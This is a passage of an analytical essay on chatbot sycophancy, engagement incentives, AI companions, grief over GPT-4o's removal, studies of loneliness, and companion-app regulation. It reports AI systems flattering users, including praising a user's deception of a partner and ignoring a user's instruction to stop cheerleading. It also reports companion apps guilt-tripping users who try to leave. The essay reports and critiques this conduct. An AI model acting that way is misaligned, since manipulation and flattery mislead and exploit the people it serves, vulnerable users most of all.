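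Herrman concluded that people were using ChatGPT much as they had used the web, except that they now did it through an "ingratiating chatbot simulation". This is a shrewd summary because he grants that most people come with an ordinary purpose, but still asks why the tool that helps them should also flatter them, which search results never did.

The study gives some reason to doubt that ChatGPT holds people's attention as a social media feed does. About 700 million people were sending some 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day each, which is modest use compared with TikTok. But the average doesn't show how many people use ChatGPT heavily, and the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection still comes to more than 300 million a week. Sorting messages by topic also can't show whether an answer helped the person who asked.

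Evidence on that last point is mixed. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports OpenAI research that found heavy users were lonelier and socialized less. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the correlation doesn't show that chatbot use caused the harm. The experiments on flattery are better evidence that a response can please users without serving them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, cites someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. A model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A user might well like that reply, but it is hard to see how it would help them.

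### Clicks and stated wishes

Dan Shipper, who runs the publication Every, thinks chatbots could escape the problem that ruined social media feeds. In *AI Can Fix Social Media’s Original Sin* (Every, 2025), he imagines a diner where a customer orders an egg-white omelet but glances at the cakes. The waiter brings cake, then more cake, until the menu offers nothing else. Shipper argues that social media works like this because it can only track what people look at and click on, which economists call revealed preference. Users can tell a chatbot what they want, so if someone says they want to read more history and less celebrity gossip, it can act on that.

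This difference is real, and perhaps the best reason to hope that chatbots will turn out better than feeds. But even when users give the model explicit instructions, the company still measures thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns, which don't record what people say they want from the product over the long run. Another commenter on the Slashdot page had repeatedly told ChatGPT to act as a devil's advocate, not a cheerleader, and to stop using the phrase "chef's kiss". It kept praising him and joked about the ban. This is only an anecdote from just after the April rollback, and someone else in the same discussion said that such instructions worked for them, but it shows how training can override a user's stated wish.

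Memory makes the difference less comforting. *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, in Helen Toner's newsletter, points out that chatbots with memory can adapt their answers to a user's past behavior, which gives companies a reason to collect more data about that behavior. Such data can reveal what tempts users as well as what they ask for.

### Outrage and agreement

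Another objection to the comparison is that the two products affect public opinion differently. Feeds reward outrage because it attracts attention, whereas chatbots tend to repeat what experts think. TheWrap's *Why AI Is the New Social Media* even says that generative AI, when it works, fulfills Facebook's original promise without making people feel bad or outraged. Herrman's observation that chatbots give the consensus on vaccines and the 2020 election partly supports this.

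Brady and Finkel accept that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but reply that researchers built those chatbots to challenge users with evidence, which is the opposite of what a company would build to maximize engagement. They also point out that Facebook never set out to polarize anyone. In 2009 it began sorting posts by popularity instead of date, and divisive posts turned out to be popular.

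Their reply answers the conspiracy experiments, but it answers less well the observation that ordinary chatbots, not built for debunking, already favor mainstream science. The analogy also overlooks the audience's role in spreading outrage. People on a feed compete for attention and learn from likes and shares to post angrier things, but a conversation with a chatbot has no audience. The more likely danger is the self-righteousness that flattery encouraged in the *Science* experiments. A chatbot could give everyone the same facts about vaccines and still tell each person that the relative they disagree with is being unreasonable.

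### How much to blame on design

In the same month that he wrote about the usage study, Herrman warned against treating "online radicalization" as a general explanation. Such a phrase appeals because it names a cause that sounds technical and lets people avoid asking what the person was like beforehand or what else was happening in their life.

The same caution should apply to chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people have used a ChatGPT with much the same manner, and most apparently wanted help with their writing or to look up a fact. If a few came to depend on it or believe its praise, the design alone can't explain why they did and others didn't. Herrman had taken a similar view of TikTok's rise.

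The companies still bear responsibility. In April 2025 ChatGPT's model changed while its users stayed the same, so only the design can explain the sudden increase in flattery. A company also chooses a chatbot's manner for everyone at once, so even a slight push toward dependence or self-righteousness reaches an enormous number of people, including those least able to resist it.

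## Attachment: companions and the users who missed GPT-4o

Herrman was writing about artificial friends before ChatGPT's flattery made news. In late December 2024, Connor Hayes, Meta's vice president for generative AI, told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". The Decoder reported that the characters would have bios and profile pictures and would post things. In a column the next month, Herrman argued that the plan continued a long process, because Facebook had already automated much of what was once social about the site. The trial figures he cited that spring fit this account well, since friends' posts had fallen to a small share of what people viewed.

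Herrman had already mocked the motive in April 2024, when Meta put a chatbot into its apps. Language Log's *Yay Newfriend again* quotes him asking, "Instead of ever leaving its apps, why not stay and chat with a bot?" One of his examples was a Meta chatbot that gave parenting advice on Facebook and claimed to have a gifted and disabled child at a New York City public school.

The public reacted to Hayes quickly and with some confusion. Journalists found AI profiles run by Meta and got them to criticize the company. One bot said that its virtual love "mirrors cult leaders' tactics", according to Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, and Meta began deleting the accounts. But 404 Media pointed out that these profiles were more than a year old and had stopped posting in April 2024, after almost all users ignored them. Hayes had instead been talking about tools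 that would let users make their own characters. People had already made hundreds of thousands with a tool that Meta released in July 2024, and had kept most of them private.

That last detail complicates Herrman's argument. He is probably right about continuity on Meta's side, since the company hoped the characters would keep people in its apps. But users didn't behave like an audience for a feed. They ignored the artificial strangers who posted in public and created characters of their own to talk to privately.

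Describing the demand for companions in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15. Karpf replied that in a world with four times as many AI friends as real ones, people would have collectively given up.

### Companions by design and by accident

Replika, Character.AI and Nomi.AI are AI companions, chatbots marketed mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. In July 2025 xAI added two animated characters for paying users of Grok, a flirtatious anime-style woman called Ani and a rude red panda called Rudy, according to Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer products, saw this as part of a "race to intimacy". She argued in The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised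 AI companions* that companies know emotional attachment increases engagement and market share. Musk defended the characters by saying they would help people strengthen their real-world connections.

The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are general assistants, say that companion-like use is rare. But so many people use these assistants that even a small share of that use could be the most common kind of AI relationship. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined 110 companion platforms and concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools still dominated.

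People often form those relationships without looking for them. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual assumption that people who get emotional support from AI set out to find it. Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris, began using ChatGPT in July 2025 to identify flowers and ask about the history of his German hometown, according to The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025). Soon he was telling it about traumas from his youth. In Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade*, a woman named Jane says she fell in love with the chatbot while they were writing a story together.

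The difference affects how freely people choose these bonds. Someone who downloads Replika has decided to have a companion before its manner can influence them, whereas Schmidt turned to ChatGPT to identify some flowers. If ChatGPT's manner drew him into confiding in it, OpenAI's choices about warmth and flattery helped create a relationship that neither he nor the company had planned.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o, twice

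When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, Altman compared it to AI from the movies. In April 2025, the model's flattery embarrassed the company. On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without notice, a change many users hated.

Some of the complaints were practical, from people whose working routines had broken. Others were about attachment, a user's emotional bond with a particular chatbot or model version, which makes changes to it feel like a loss. Ingram collects several examples in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*. One user wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Another tried talking to GPT-5 and wrote, "It feels like a taxidermy of him". The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI,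 a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, put up an emergency post to help members cope.

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake, and said their attachment seemed "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He promised only to "watch usage" while deciding how long to keep the old models. Jane was relieved, but feared that OpenAI could still take GPT-4o away again.

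He had less reason to be surprised than he suggested. In February 2023 Replika stopped its chatbots from having sexual conversations, and users complained that their companions' personalities had vanished too. The company's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and soon restored the feature.

The episode both supports and weakens Herrman's charge that AI companies try to lock people in. Users were clearly locked in, since a rival's chatbot would have been no more "him" than GPT-5 was, and getting the old personality back now required a subscription. But a company set on exploiting that bond would hardly have removed the model. OpenAI seems to have discovered how attached people were only after it did so.

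What the users missed is less clear. The writer Ryan Broderick, whom Ingram quotes, thought that by "cold" they meant less effusively sycophantic. That is plausible, but the experiments in *Science* showed that warmth and flattery can be separated, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in both. A week after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. GPT-4o's defenders were still dissatisfied, and later said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also lacked emotion and understanding. They may have wanted the flattery, or one familiar character, and noticed every departure from it.

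In October 2025 Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. He wrote that it would act like a friend if the user wanted that, and not because OpenAI was "usage-maxxing". He also said that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) read the very public announcement as OpenAI's way of telling users who had been demanding such things that it had heard them.

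OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, and said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. At ChatGPT's size, that is several hundred thousand people. The figure understates the model's appeal, because people on the free tier couldn't choose it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that most healthy users would probably be fine, but that some were so connected to GPT-4o that they might grieve for it. She also thought isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot.

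### How many people feel a bond

Survey estimates of how common AI companionship is vary widely, mostly because the surveys measure different things. Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, found that nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds in a survey of the United States and Britain had some experience using chatbots for companionship. But under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds reported an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026).

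Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, and that a third of those people consider their chatbot a friend. The second figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which describes a survey of 1,000 people who already used AI for emotional or social purposes. Multiplying the two figures gives about 9% as the share of all adult internet users who consider their chatbot a friend.

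That is close to Pasquarelli's figure and not far from an earlier one. In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, 6% said they had felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* calls this "vanishingly rare", but 6% of American adults is more than 15 million people, and some respondents may have been embarrassed to say yes. Still, the surveys that measure bonds rather than use agree fairly well. Most people who try a chatbot for company don't become attached to it, and the GPT-4o protesters were unusual even among heavy users of AI.

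The number of people who turn to AI for personal support may be rising. In July 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* described a growing tendency to do so among British users.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of this in March 2025. In one, OpenAI used software to look for emotional content in millions of ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. In the other, the researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal. The link between heavy use and loneliness that Platformer reported held in every condition, and heavy users were also more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

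The random assignment doesn't show that this pattern is causal, because the researchers assigned each person's voice setting and type of conversation, but the participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made a person both lonelier and more talkative. To test whether use itself causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

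In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The people who took the longer break ended up less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). If the longer break had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. They also spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

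Participants knew which group they were in, so those taking the two-week break may have expected to feel better or made a point of going out. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence of cause than the earlier correlations.

It also points away from personality. Of the participants, 84.4% said that productivity was their most frequent use of AI. Many explained that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. On this account a perfectly dull chatbot could make people lonelier too, because every useful answer replaces a question to a colleague or a friend. Herrman treats talk of utility as a distraction from the way companies hold people's attention. Here the utility seems to have done the damage. (The experiment didn't vary the chatbot's manner, so a warmer one might still do more.)

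### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Researchers at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot responded with emotional manipulation roughly four times in ten, such as by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell.

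That multiple sounds more dramatic than it is, since people who get an ordinary goodbye do very little afterwards. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Manipulative replies also made people more inclined to quit the app. A company that ran an A/B test on such replies and counted only messages would choose replies that its users disliked and that might eventually drive them away. The experiments covered products built for relationships and don't show that ChatGPT does the same.

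### "Lonely, not stupid"

People with AI companions reply that they chose the relationship and it helps them. Sara Megan Kay, who started using Replika in 2021 and writes a blog called "My Husband, the Replika", told Axios that most people like her know exactly what they are getting into. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said. She doesn't think most people would choose AI over human connection. She had spent years trying to get what she needed from the people in her life.

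Many of GPT-4o's defenders call the criticism a moral panic, and Ingram largely takes their side. He points out that people have always doted on pets and mourned them, though pets can't talk. He knows of terrible cases, including a teenager who killed himself after hours of conversation with a chatbot, and he wants safeguards for people in crisis. But he sees no downside to a harmless attachment that makes a lonely person less lonely.

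This reply is right about the condescension. Telling someone to find human friends is easy but doesn't help much if they have already tried. Some products also aim to help people connect with other people. In a Stanford study, autistic adults who practiced with a specialized chatbot called Noora learned empathy skills that carried over to real interactions.

The reply is less convincing on whether users can judge the help they get. Kay knows that her husband, Jack, is software, and says he's generally agreeable but isn't afraid to tell her no. She may well be right, but participants in the *Science* experiments also described flattering models as objective, so a user's confidence that a chatbot would disagree with them isn't good evidence that it does. Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Nomi.AI, told Axios that sycophancy remains the hardest problem in companion AI. "We chose this" is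 also a better defense for Kay, who went looking for a companion, than for Schmidt, who didn't.

A user's choice also doesn't excuse a company from responsibility for its product. In January 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or suffered other harm after using its app. Kimberly Russell, a lawyer who works on such cases, says adults are becoming dependent and isolated too.

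### A doctor's protections

In 2025 Altman called for chatbot conversations to have the kind of legal confidentiality that patients have with doctors, because people were telling ChatGPT their most personal problems. Herrman objected that this would give AI companies a doctor's protections with little of a doctor's responsibility. Doctors need a license, owe their patients a duty of care and can lose their careers for neglecting it. Schmidt had been confiding in a chatbot that OpenAI could take away overnight without offering a referral.

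Herrman's criticism is a good reason to give the companies more duties, but a weaker reason to deny users confidentiality. Confidentiality exists mainly for the patient's sake, and someone who has told ChatGPT about a childhood trauma has an interest in keeping it out of court whether or not OpenAI deserves the privilege. His complaint is stronger when applied to OpenAI's own use of the conversations, because a doctor may not use what a patient says to sell advertising, whereas OpenAI now uses past chats to choose ads.

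Lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots, mostly companion products. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human, which Kay already knows. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it is arguable whether it covers a general assistant like ChatGPT, even when a user treats it as a friend.
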